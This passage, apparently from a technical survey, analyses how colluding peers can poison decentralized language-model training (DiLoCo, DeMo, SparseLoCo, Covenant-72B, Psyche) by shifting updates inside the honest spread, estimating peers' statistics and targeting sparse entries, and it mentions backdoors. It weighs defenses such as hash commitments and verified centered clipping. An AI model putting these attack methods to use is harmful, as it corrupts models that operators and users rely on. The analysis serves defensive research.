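However, having so few peers gives colluders more room to shift their updates without triggering the filter. In the example with 16 honest updates, the total spread of 0.84 is divided among only 15 directions, so the variance in each is 0.056. In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at √20 times the honest variance, which here is 0.25. Four colluders could shift their updates by 1.25 before the variance reached that level, further than the 0.98 that min-max allows. The average would then move by 0.25, compared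 with an honest mean of 0.40. A lower threshold would leave less room, but the filter would then discard honest updates in rounds when they spread more than usual.

### How the total push depends on H

All these attacks scale with the honest spread, which grows with H, but a larger H also means fewer rounds. The earlier simple model of a round shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a run has N inner steps in total at a fixed inner learning rate η. With σ² again for gradient noise and ζ² for lasting differences between peers, a typical honest pseudo-gradient lies η√(Hσ² + H²ζ²) from the honest mean.

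If the attacker can move the combined update by z times this distance, always in the same direction, the total push over the N/H rounds is

(N/H) × zη√(Hσ² + H²ζ²) = zηN√(σ²/H + ζ²).

When noise dominates, the room per round grows like √H but the number of rounds falls like 1/H, so the total falls like 1/√H. When lasting differences dominate, the room per round grows like H, which cancels the fall in the number of rounds, so the total stays at zηNζ for any H.

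Over the same run, the honest signal moves the model by ηN times the signal's length. The next table gives the attacker's total push as a fraction of that movement, for σ² = 100, a signal of length 1 and z = 0.16 (four attackers among 20 peers, with median aggregation).

| H | Rounds in 15,000 steps | Noise only | Noise and differences (ζ² = 1) | Differences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
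| 30 | 500 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

At H = 1, four attackers could outweigh all honest progress. At H = 500, they could cancel 7% of it if peers drew their data at random from one source, and about a sixth if the data differed. With eight attackers, z is 0.67 and each of these fractions is about 4.3 times as large. Even at H = 500, eight attackers could cancel about three quarters of honest progress if the data differed.

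None of the attack studies in this section varied H, so this scaling is a prediction from a simple model. The image experiments by Allouah and colleagues, with 5 to 35 local steps, are consistent with the predicted direction, although the longer rounds probably also used more data.

The prediction depends most on noise being independent from step to step. If honest peers drift apart persistently during a round, their differences add up like ζ and the advantage of long rounds disappears. The similarities measured in *Streaming DiLoCo* suggest this happens to some extent. At a cosine of 0.1, the honest spread is three times the signal, so four attackers could push with about half the signal's strength and eight with twice its strength. Similarities were lower than that for most of the run, which would let attackers push harder still.

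The calculation also assumes a fixed total number of inner steps. If an operator instead kept the number of exchanges fixed and used longer rounds to do more work, the total push would grow like √H, while honest progress would grow like H. Charles and colleagues found that a higher outer learning rate works best at larger H, but raising it enlarges the push and the honest movement by the same factor.

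A total also doesn't capture how the damage is spread over time. In the noise-only case, one round at H = 500 gives the attacker 22 times as much room as one step at H = 1, so the damage arrives in fewer, larger pieces. If a single bad update can destabilize a run, the size of each piece matters more than the total.

Some pushes fade because honest training pulls the model back between malicious updates in directions where the loss curves upwards. In directions that hardly change the loss on honest data, nothing corrects the shift, and it accumulates as the formula assumes. A backdoor may rely on such directions, since ordinary text would seldom contain its trigger. A push that always points the same way is also easier to find in a peer's history, because its sum grows faster than that of honest noise. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues,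 2020) uses this difference to identify malicious workers.

### What the attacker has to know

To place an update inside the honest spread, the attacker has to know roughly the mean and spread of the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that the attacker sees every honest update first. If all peers draw from the same data, colluders can train honestly and use the mean and standard deviation of their own updates as estimates for all peers.

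That worked well in the table above, where attackers who did not see the honest gradients did nearly as much damage as those who did. Choudhary and colleagues found a larger difference on CIFAR-10, their hardest task, where HIDRA lowered accuracy by 26 points with partial knowledge and 62 points with full knowledge. On handwritten digits, HIDRA with partial knowledge lowered accuracy by 86 points, almost the same as with full knowledge.

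The estimate would be poor in a small DiLoCo run. The mean of four colluders' updates typically differs from the mean of 16 honest ones by 0.56 standard deviations in each parameter, more than three times the intended shift of 0.16. These errors vary from round to round while the shift stays the same, so the push still accumulates, but many of the malicious values would no longer be the median. An attacker who wants to push directly against the honest mean has the same difficulty. When updates have a pairwise similarity of 0.1, the colluders' mean has a cosine of only 0.44 with the mean of the 16 honest updates, and at 0.01 the cosine is 0.07. Colluders also have to complete the 500 inner steps to obtain an estimate, while other attacks let them skip that computation.

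Public uploads make the task much easier, because colluders can wait, download what others have posted, and calculate the mean and spread with a few operations per value. They do not need every update, since seeing 12 of the 16 honest ones would reduce the typical error from 0.56 to 0.14 standard deviations.

The remaining obstacle for colluders is having to download many large files and upload their own before the deadline. They may also miss updates that honest peers post at the last moment. Shortening the upload window makes the attack harder, but it also excludes honest peers with slow connections. The network could instead require every peer to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its update, and to release the update only after all fingerprints are in. Colluders would then have to commit to their updates before seeing any honest ones from that round, using only their own training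 and the shared models from earlier rounds.

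## Compressed and sparse updates

The rules and attacks described so far assume that every peer sends a value for every parameter. In the live open runs, each peer sends only a small share of its values and chooses which ones. A median then draws on few values per parameter, and an attacker can choose which parameters to target as well as what values to send.

### How the three compressors work

In DeMo, each peer i keeps its own momentum Mᵢ, and every training step goes as follows.

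1. The peer adds its new gradient to its momentum: Mᵢ ← βMᵢ + Gᵢ.
2. It cuts each weight matrix of Mᵢ into blocks of 64 × 64 values and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the block's 4,096 values as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns, as JPEG compression does with images.
3. It sends the k largest strengths in each block, with their positions.
4. It converts those k strengths back into parameter values and subtracts them from Mᵢ, which then holds only what the peer has not yet sent.
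5. The peers average the strengths they receive, reverse the transform, and move each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the result.

Peng and colleagues found that without the subtraction in step 4, peers kept sending almost the same components and training got worse. Subtracting only a fifth of the sent values worked better than subtracting all of them. For the 1.18-billion-parameter model, a peer sends 110 megabytes per step at k = 32 and 3.4 megabytes at k = 1, compared with 2,417 megabytes in data-parallel training.

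DisTrO can send only the signs of these strengths, which makes messages more than three times smaller. Nous Research, which built this option into its Psyche network for open training, reports that the magnitudes add practically no information.

SparseLoCo skips the transform and compresses the pseudo-gradient Δᵢ that a peer has built up over H AdamW steps. Each peer has an error-feedback buffer eᵢ, which starts at zero. One round computes

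eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ
sᵢ = Q(Top-k(eᵢ))
eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ
θ ← θ − α(s₁ + … + sₙ)/n

with β = 0.95. Top-k keeps the k largest entries of each block of 4,096. The function Q sorts the selected values of each weight matrix into four bins, so the peer sends a two-bit bin number for each value and one representative value per bin. The positions take more space than the values. At k = 128, they cost 6.6 bits each, close to the theoretical minimum of 6.3.

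Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight peers. The last column is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Loss | Message | Exchanges | Total sent per peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | 100% | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
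| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2.86 | 40 MB | 2,445 | 98 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo almost matches data-parallel training while sending nearly 900 times less data. The ranking of DeMo and DiLoCo is less certain, because Peng and colleagues found that DeMo outperformed DiLoCo at comparable compression on a 300-million-parameter model.

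SparseLoCo's two-bit code does not limit the size of a malicious update, because each peer supplies its own four representative values and an attacker can make them arbitrarily large. SparseLoCo therefore needs a norm limit as much as DiLoCo does.

### Error feedback delays and mixes information

*The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018) gives an example of what can go wrong when peers choose entries independently. One peer has the gradient (−1001, 500) and another has (1001, 500). Their sum is (0, 1000), so only the second parameter should move. But if each peer sends only its largest entry, which holds most of its gradient, the two messages cancel and neither parameter moves. *An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that mismatched positions break the guarantee that compression error shrinks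 for the combined gradient.

Error feedback corrects this, but with a delay. If both gradients stay the same and β = 1, each peer's buffer holds 1,000 for the second parameter after two rounds. In the third round it grows to 1,500, which exceeds 1,001, so both peers send it. The sum is 3,000, the correct total for three rounds, but all of it arrives in the third.

The delay can be much longer with real buffers. If peers send one entry in 64 and send every entry equally often, an entry waits 64 rounds on average. At β = 0.95, a contribution shrinks by 96% in that time.

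While an entry waits, its buffer holds

Δ(t) + βΔ(t−1) + β²Δ(t−2) + …,

where t is the current round. This is the formula for momentum. At β = 0.95, a constant signal grows up to 20-fold in the buffer and independent noise only about 3.2-fold, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves about sixfold. Worker momentum helped Karimireddy and colleagues' centered clipping for the same reason.

Sarfi and colleagues tested the resemblance by giving each DiLoCo peer its own outer momentum and deleting the largest 25% of its entries after every round. The loss was 2.761, against 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo. Over the first 20 rounds, the local momentum buffers had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the global momentum. This helps explain why SparseLoCo can drop outer momentum.

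The two differ in robustness, however. With worker momentum, the robust rule receives the whole averaged vector, whereas SparseLoCo peers send only the largest entries of their buffer. An entry is often large because its noise happened to add up, so the entries sent are likely to be noisier than the buffer as a whole.

The buffer also makes a message hard to check. An auditor who knows a peer's data and starting model can recompute Δᵢ, but the message also depends on leftovers from earlier rounds, which only the peer has. A malicious peer can claim that almost any direction is a leftover. To check one message, the auditor would have to replay about 60 rounds, or 1,800 inner steps at H = 30, which would rebuild the buffer to within about 5%. Even then, small numerical differences could change which entries are largest.

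DeMo has the same difficulty. At the recommended β of 0.999, a gradient that the peer has not sent takes about 3,000 steps to fade to 5% of its size. Nous Research notes that DisTrO messages depend partly on each node's internal state, so honest nodes with the same data can send different results. It calls practical verification an open problem.

### A median of mostly zeros

In the Covenant-72B run, up to 20 peers each sent 64 of every 4,096 entries. If 20 peers chose independently, an average of 0.31 peers would send any given entry. 73% of entries would receive no values, 23% would receive a value from one peer, 3.5% from two, and 0.4% from three or more.

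A coordinate-wise median treats a missing entry as zero. With 20 peers, the median of an entry can be nonzero only if at least ten of them send that entry with the same sign. The chance that ten or more send it at all, whatever the sign, is about one in 7 trillion, so the median of an update with 72 billion entries would almost certainly be zero everywhere. A trimmed mean with b = 4 can be nonzero only where at least five peers send the entry, which happens for about one entry in 85,000. Either rule would stop training even if there were no attacker.

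Taking the median over only the peers that sent an entry would instead let a single peer set most of the values, because 86% of the entries that anyone sends have only one sender. Four colluders, a fifth of the network, could gain more control by agreeing to send the same entries. On average, only 0.25 honest peers would send each of those entries, so the colluders would hold the majority at almost all of them.

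Averages face the same choice of what to divide by. DeMo and SparseLoCo divide by the number of all peers, and the alternative is to divide by the number of senders. With 20 peers, the results are:

| Who sends the entry | Average over all peers | Average over senders |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest peers, each sending 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One honest peer, sending 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One malicious peer, sending −1 | −0.05 | −1 |
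| Four colluders, each sending −1 | −0.20 | −1 |

Dividing by the total number of peers moves an entry further when more peers support it. Dividing by the number of senders gives a lone attacker as much effect on an entry as five honest peers who agree. A higher outer learning rate could make the first column's steps as long as the second's, but it would preserve the ratios between entries. Averaging over all peers is therefore safer, although a lone sender still decides the direction of any entry that only it sends.

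Sparsity also weakens rules that compare whole updates. Two peers that independently choose which positions to send share only one position per block on average, so their messages are almost perpendicular even if their full buffers are similar. Krum would then select an all-zero update over any honest one, as it does with nearly perpendicular pseudo-gradients.

DeMo allows a partial fix. Each wave pattern covers a whole block, so reversing the transform turns a sparse message into a dense one. A median taken after that step would compare 20 non-zero values for almost every parameter. This approach requires reversing the transform once for each peer instead of once for their average, and it does not stop attacks that stay within the spread of honest peers' values.

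### Do honest peers choose the same entries?

All these figures assume that peers choose independently. Honest peers train on similar data from the same model, so their choices probably overlap more than they would by chance. No one appears to have published the overlap for SparseLoCo or DeMo. Nous Research lists the Jaccard index (shared choices divided by total distinct choices) among its tests of whether two results match, but gives no typical values.

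The cosine of 0.75 that Sarfi and colleagues measured gives an indirect estimate of how much the entries sent by different peers overlap. If eight buffers have the same norm and are equally similar to one another, and each has a cosine of 0.75 with their average, any two have a cosine of about 0.5. That is far above the similarity of 0.1 or less between pseudo-gradients in *Streaming DiLoCo*, as expected if buffers average out noise over many rounds. If the entries are also normally distributed, two peers that each send one entry in 64 would have about 12% of those entries in common, compared with 1.6% by chance.

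Even this much agreement would not make the median work, because only about one entry in a thousand would be sent by at least ten of 20 peers. The estimate also comes from the start of training, when peers' updates tend to agree most in *Streaming DiLoCo*, and from a variant in which peers still exchanged dense updates.

Longer rounds help a little because they favor denser messages. With eight peers, Sarfi and colleagues got the lowest loss by sending 3.12% of entries at H = 15 and 25% at H = 100. If 20 peers each sent a quarter of their entries, each entry would come from five peers on average. If peers chose entries independently, a median over all peers would still be zero for more than 98% of entries, but a median over only the senders would have several values to compare.

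### Signs and majority votes

If every peer sends only the sign of each entry in its update, an enormous value counts no more than a tiny one. The best-known method of this kind, signSGD with majority vote, moves each parameter in the direction that most peers choose. Attackers therefore gain no influence by sending huge values, but they can still collude to vote for the wrong direction.

Suppose that four of 20 peers always vote against the true direction and each of the 16 honest peers votes for it with probability p. On average, honest votes for the true direction outnumber honest votes against it by 16(2p − 1), which exceeds the colluders' four votes only if p is above 0.625. If the noise is normal and the signal is spread evenly over the parameters, p is about 0.63 when the cosine similarity between honest updates is 0.1. When the similarity is 0.05, p falls to about 0.59, and the colluders'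 votes outweigh the honest lead on average.

A majority vote can also fail without an attacker. If three peers have a gradient of 1 and a fourth has −5, the mean is −0.5 but the vote is positive. The vote in effect returns the sign of the median, so it has the median's bias when the noise is skewed.

Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, object that signSGD can fail to converge, even on some convex problems, and that its robustness proof covers only attackers who multiply their gradients by factors chosen before they see those gradients. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* adds that the proof requires honest gradients to follow identical distributions with a single peak.

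DisTrO's sign messages protect less against colluders than a vote on every component, because each sender chooses which components to vote on. Colluders can all pick the same components, where few honest peers will vote. If the 16 honest peers choose different components, their messages are perpendicular and equally long, so their sum is four times as long as one message. Four colluders who send identical messages produce a sum of the same length, just as they do with normalized updates.

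### Methods that prove robustness under compression

Proofs in this field describe a compressor by the share q of an update's squared length that it is guaranteed to keep:

‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − q)‖x‖².

For top-k, q is at least k divided by the number of entries, which is 1/64 in the Covenant setting. It is usually higher. For example, if the entries are normally distributed, the largest 1/64 of them account for about 12% of the squared length.

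Ghosh and colleagues use the simplest defense. Each peer sends a compressed gradient, and the server discards the updates with the largest norms and averages the rest. The discarded share must be at least as large as the malicious share f. With error feedback, peers add what compression left out to their next gradient, which improved both the theoretical error and the results in experiments. Without error feedback, the proof requires at least

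q > 8f − 8f² + 4f³,

and the version with error feedback has a similar condition. This allows about 14% malicious peers without compression, but only 0.2% at q = 1/64. Even at q = 0.12, the limit is 1.5%, which is less than one peer in 20. Like norm clipping, the filter also leaves direction unrestricted.

Later methods avoid applying the robust rule to sparse messages. In Byz-EF21, which Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, introduced, the server stores a dense estimate gᵢ of each peer's gradient. The peer sends only a compressed correction:

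cᵢ = C(∇fᵢ − gᵢ), and then gᵢ ← gᵢ + cᵢ.

If a peer's gradient is (3, 2) and its estimate starts at (0, 0), top-1 compression sends the 3 first and the 2 at the next step. The estimate is then close to the gradient if the gradient has barely changed. The server applies the robust rule to the n dense estimates, so a median has n actual values for each parameter. Each estimate gᵢ is the sum of what the peer has sent, so anyone who has seen all of the peer's messages can rebuild it, which makes it easy to audit in this respect. SparseLoCo's buffer instead holds what a peer has not sent.

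As training converges, corrections shrink and the honest peers' estimates differ only as much as their data do, which Rammal and colleagues say leaves attackers less and less room to hide in the noise. But each peer has to compute its gradient on all its data at every step, which is impossible in language-model pre-training. The error that remains after long training is of order (κ + √κ)ζ², where ζ² measures how much the peers' data differ. With two malicious peers out of 20 and the best possible κ of 0.125, this is nearly four times the κζ² achievable without compression.

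*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed both limitations with Byz-EF21-SGDM. Each peer computes gradients on ordinary batches, averages them into a local momentum, and sends compressed corrections, which the server applies to its estimate of that momentum. The proof assumes gradient noise has bounded variance, and the remaining error is of order κζ².

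In their test, nine of 20 peers were malicious, and each peer sent a tenth of the entries in its update while training a small network on handwritten characters. With nearest-neighbor mixing and the geometric median, accuracy was 80.4% without an attack and between 77.5% and 78.0% under reversed signs, false labels or inner-product manipulation. The subtler attack, *A Little Is Enough*, again did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 70.8%.

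*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) presents Byz-DM21, which averages the momentum a second time before compressing it. When the averaging is slow, this roughly halves the variance of honest messages. Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach a gradient of length ε. A variant reduces this to the order of 1/ε³ by computing a second gradient on each new batch, at the previous model. Both methods converged faster than Byz-EF21-SGDM on a binary classification task with eight malicious peers out of 20.

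RoSDHB, the method in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness*, makes all peers report the same k entries, which a shared random seed selects at each step. Peers therefore do not have to send positions, and attackers cannot choose which entries to attack. The server receives n values for each selected entry, scales them up to compensate for the entries left out, and adds each peer's values to a momentum vector that it keeps for that peer. It then applies the robust rule to those vectors.

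On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% accuracy under inner-product manipulation, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method from Rammal and colleagues. Peers in that test sent at least a quarter of their entries. The theorem caps the learning rate in proportion to the share of entries sent, so if peers send one entry in 64, the largest learning rate it allows is 64 times smaller than without compression.

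| Method | What peers send | What the robust rule compares | Gradient in the proof | Remaining error, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-EF21 | Corrections to a gradient estimate | Dense estimates | All local data | (κ + √κ)ζ² |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | Corrections to a momentum estimate | Dense estimates | One batch | κζ² |
| Byz-DM21 | Corrections to a double-momentum estimate | Dense estimates | One batch | κζ² |
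| RoSDHB | Values at shared random positions | Momentum kept by the server | All local data | κζ²/(1 − κB²) |

As in earlier bounds, B² measures the part of the data differences that grows with the gradient.

### Why the proofs do not cover SparseLoCo or DeMo

All these methods exchange a message after every gradient, while SparseLoCo takes H AdamW steps before each exchange. This difference matters most for methods that send corrections. Their proofs assume that a peer's gradient changes little when the shared model moves little, so that the server's estimate of the gradient can approach it. But a pseudo-gradient also depends on H new batches and on the peer's own AdamW averages. If two successive pseudo-gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the correction from one to the other is 1.4 times as long as the new pseudo-gradient, so sending corrections makes compression harder.

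Averaging pseudo-gradients over several rounds would make them change more slowly, but a run may not have enough rounds. In the worst case, sending one entry in 64 closes 1/64 of the squared gap per round, so halving it takes 44 rounds. DiLoCo's main experiment had 128 rounds. Allouah and colleagues' 2024 theorem covers many local steps without compression, and *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness* leaves combining local steps with compression to future work.

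DeMo meets the condition of a single local step but violates others. Each peer subtracts its message from its momentum instead of using the message to correct a public estimate of that momentum. DeMo then averages the messages without a robust rule and takes the sign of the result. Peng and colleagues' convergence theorem also assumes that every peer is honest. Still, DeMo is much closer than SparseLoCo to Byz-EF21-SGDM. The cosine transform preserves lengths, so the guarantee for top-k also holds when top-k is applied to the transform's coefficients, and DeMo peers could send corrections to a public estimate of their momentum in that form. The final sign step would still need a new proof.

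Memory would be a serious obstacle in a large open run. In Covenant-72B, every peer combines the updates itself, so it would have to store a dense estimate for each of the 20 participants, which takes 2.9 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Byz-EF21-SGDM also begins with an uncompressed message from each peer, which would take a newcomer more than five hours to upload (144 gigabytes at 60 megabits per second). The proofs assume a fixed group of peers, so they do not cover peers joining or leaving.

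Shared positions would be easier to add to SparseLoCo, since peers need only a common seed to choose the same random positions, and a median would again have 20 values for each selected entry. But random positions miss the most important entries. When Sarfi and colleagues replaced top-k with random choices at a density of 3.12%, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98, well above dense DiLoCo's 2.76. *An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor* looks for a way to pick informative entries at positions that all peers share. Its aim is faster communication, but such a compressor would also give a robust rule several values to compare for each entry.

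## Where updates are combined and who can inspect them

Robust rules such as a median or a filter need each update separately. Many training systems never collect the updates in one place, because an average needs only their sum, which peers can compute with far less traffic. Whether a network can use a robust rule therefore depends on how it transmits updates.

### Ring all-reduce hides individual updates

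An all-reduce gives every peer the sum of all the updates. In the ring version, each of the n peers cuts its update into n slices and exchanges data only with its two neighbors. For each slice, one peer sends its values to the next, which adds its own and passes the total on, until the last peer in line holds the full sum. The summed slices then go around the ring until every peer has all of them. Each peer sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of one update, which is less than two updates however many peers take part. An all-gather instead delivers every separate update to every peer, so each peer receives n − 1 updates and its traffic grows with the number of peers.

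In a ring of 14 peers, the third peer in line might receive 2.0 as the sum of the first two peers' values for some parameter. It cannot tell whether those values were 0.9 and 1.1 or 19 and −17. No peer has all 14 values, so none can compute the median. A peer can work out its two neighbors' values by comparing the final sum with what it received and passed on, but only for one slice each.

The ring also gives an attacker more power than the usual threat model assumes. The last peer to add to a slice sees the sum of all the others before adding its own values, so it can set that slice of the average to whatever it wants. When the finished slices are then passed around the ring, any peer can send on an altered copy, leaving the peers after it with a different model.

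*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a ring of this kind with up to 14 nodes on three continents. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges. Nodes sent 8-bit values but added them in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The median exchange took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds worldwide. With 14 nodes and 10 billion parameters, each node sends about 18.6 gigabytes per exchange. An all-gather would raise that to 130 gigabytes and, at the worldwide speed, take about 55 minutes, which is longer than the 38 minutes of training.

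No participant in that run could have computed a median, and each had to trust all the others. The nodes communicated over an encrypted private network, which keeps outsiders out but does not restrict what an approved participant adds to the sum. The system's own checks detect nodes that stop responding. It drops a node that sends no heartbeat signal for six seconds, and if a node fails during an exchange, it repeats the exchange without that node. A new node downloads the current model from a node already in the run, so it has to trust that node too.

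### Shared storage and the price of seeing every update

Compression changes this calculation. Sarfi and colleagues published message sizes for a 512-million-parameter model. Based on those sizes, the next table shows how much one peer would have to download to get separate updates from 20 peers over 15 training steps, and how long that would take at 500 megabits per second.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Exchanges in 15 steps | Download | Time |
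|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | 100% | 15 | 306 GB | 82 minutes |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 1 | 10.2 GB | 164 seconds |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 15 | 3.0 GB | 48 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 1 | 0.34 GB | 5.5 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 1 | 0.11 GB | 1.7 seconds |

Each peer would receive 0.97 gigabytes in a ring all-reduce of the dense DiLoCo updates. Twenty separate SparseLoCo updates at the higher density total about a third of that, so a peer can see everyone's compressed update while receiving less data than it would for one dense sum.

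Sparse updates also lose much of their advantage in an all-reduce, because peers choose different entries and the partial sums become less sparse as they are combined. If 20 peers each pick one entry in 64 independently, the full sum has values in 27% of entries, 17 times as many as a single message. Sarfi and colleagues note that SparseLoCo can still use an all-reduce where a fast one is available, but the peers could then no longer see the separate updates.

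The Covenant-72B run used an all-gather through shared storage. Each peer uploaded its update to its own folder on Cloudflare's storage service. A validator picked at most 20 updates per round, and every peer downloaded those and computed the average itself. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of training. Their compression ratio of 146 implies about 2 gigabytes per update, or 39 gigabytes for 20. Downloading that much in 70 seconds takes about 4.5 gigabits per second, nine times the 500-megabit limit they give, so the limit may be in megabytes. Twenty dense 8-bit updates would total 1.44 terabytes and take about 43 minutes to download at the same speed, more than twice as long as the training.

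With this arrangement, any peer could run Krum, a trimmed mean or any other rule, although a coordinate-wise median of such sparse messages is almost entirely zeros. All peers must apply the same rule to the same files, or their models will diverge. Because each peer controls its own folder, a malicious one might replace its file after some of the others had downloaded it. Sarfi and colleagues mention that the storage service time-stamps updates, which would help expose the swap. Each peer could also detect and reject a substituted copy by checking it against a published hash (a short fingerprint of the file).

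The peers also have to trust the validator to choose which updates are used. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of those updates were used. A dishonest validator could select only colluders, and no rule applied afterwards would help. But every participant can see the stored submissions, so others could run a simple filter on the full set and compare the result with the validator's choice.

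### A central synchronizer

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, combines updates in one place, a central synchronizer. Groups of machines called learners train at their own pace and report their progress to it after every step. When part of the model is due for an update, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, plus a short grace period if there is time to spare. It then fetches that part of the model from each of them, merges the copies, takes the outer step and sends out the result.

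The synchronizer holds each learner's parameters separately, so it could replace its weighted average with a median or a distance filter without adding traffic. The learners would have no protection against a malicious synchronizer, because they overwrite their own parameters with whatever it sends. The minimum number of learners per round would also need to be higher than hardware failures require. For example, if two of eight learners are colluding and the minimum is three, those two could form a majority of a round by finishing early.

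Google built and tested the system to handle failures, not deliberate attacks. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, eight learners kept 80% of the cluster's capacity doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could change size as chips failed.

### Gossip leaves each peer with two updates to compare

Gossip methods need neither a central machine nor a global sum. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* studies pairwise variants, in which peers form random pairs each round and each pair averages what it holds. A failed link then only slows the spread of information, whereas it can abort an entire ring all-reduce.

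Each peer can inspect its partner's full update but can compare it only with its own. Taking the median doesn't help, because the median of two values is their average, and a pair with one malicious member has no honest majority. A peer could trust its own update and clip its partner's distance from it. But two honest updates of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 are 1.34 apart, so a clipping radius large enough to leave honest updates unchanged would also admit an update pointing in almost any direction.

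The peers' models also differ slightly at the start of each round, which adds to the honest spread. For plain SGD without attackers, the paper bounds the mean squared distance between two peers' models by

2η²σ²HF,

where η is the inner learning rate and σ² limits the gradient noise. F is 1 for ordinary DiLoCo and more than 2 if peers only ever mix in pairs. A filter may therefore have to tolerate more than twice the squared distance between honest models, and the allowance still grows with H. Another variant computes a global average in the background during the next round's training, which gives F = 2. If peers compute that average with an all-reduce, they are back to seeing only sums.

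### What Psyche's witnesses check

In Psyche, the Nous Research network for DisTrO training, peers send their compressed results directly to one another. Each peer announces its result with a hash, and the others download the file that matches the hash, so everyone gets the same version. Every peer therefore has each peer's individual result and could filter them, as with shared storage.

Nous Research describes a coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, that supplies the randomness for assigning training data and choosing some peers as witnesses. A witness uses a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero, to record which results peers have shared, and sends the filter to the coordinator. To record a result, the witness applies several hash functions to it, which give positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. The witness has not recorded a result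 if any of its bits is still zero, and probably has if all of them are one, although other results may have set the same bits.

The filter is therefore evidence that a result was available, but not that its values are correct. A list of random signs would pass if it arrived on time. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement by LambdaClass, which helps to develop Psyche, lists recomputation as a separate task that selected nodes should do, although it also describes witnesses as "verifying received results", which sounds like a stronger check. Recomputing a peer's work takes about as much computation as the work itself, so the computation needed for each such check grows with H.

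Psyche's peers have to trust that enough witnesses are honest. Training pauses if too few witnesses send proofs, so malicious ones could stall a run by staying silent. The coordinator also removes a peer when enough others report receiving nothing from it, so colluding peers could expel an honest one with false reports. Lidin and colleagues list Psyche's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run as open only to approved participants, so its progress is not evidence that these checks would work against untrusted participants.

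### Centered clipping inside an all-reduce

In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) found a way to compare peers' separate values without the traffic of an all-gather. They used a butterfly all-reduce, in which each peer is responsible for one slice of the parameters and receives every peer's values for that slice. It can then apply a robust rule to the n separate values it holds for each parameter.

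1. Each peer computes a gradient, cuts it into n slices and publishes a hash of each slice.
2. It sends each slice to the peer in charge of it. That peer combines the n versions with centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers jointly draw a random direction. For each slice, every peer publishes the inner product of that direction with its own clipped difference from the result. If the peer in charge did its job correctly, these numbers add up to zero.
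4. Randomly chosen validators each recompute another peer's gradient instead of computing one of their own. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the peers repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

The third step works because centered clipping, run until it converges, ends at a point where the clipped differences sum to zero. A dishonest peer has to commit to its result before anyone knows the random direction, so it cannot choose an error that the test would miss. Colluders could publish false numbers to hide the error, but they would risk a ban when a validator checked them.

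Each peer sends about two updates' worth of data, as in ring all-reduce, plus a number of small messages that grows with the square of the number of peers. For 20 peers, these messages add up to hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is negligible next to millions of parameters. No single peer has to be trustworthy as long as more than half are honest. Newcomers must compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their gradients count, so an operator needs a lot of compute to register many accounts.

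Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol by training ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on Wikipedia text with 16 machines, seven of them malicious. Each step had one validator, and the attacks began at step 1,000 or 5,000. Some attacks raised the loss significantly, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Without attacks, the protocol raised the loss by at most 1.3%. The researchers left out *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at each step to compute the honest mean. In image tests with the same share of attackers, *A Little Is Enough* was the only attack that required a second validator.

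### What would change with H inner steps

The protocol exchanges gradients at every step, but most of it would work unchanged on pseudo-gradients. Slices, hashes and random directions do not depend on what a vector represents, and peers would need them only once every H steps. The clipping radius would have to be adjusted to the length of the updates, as with any use of clipping.

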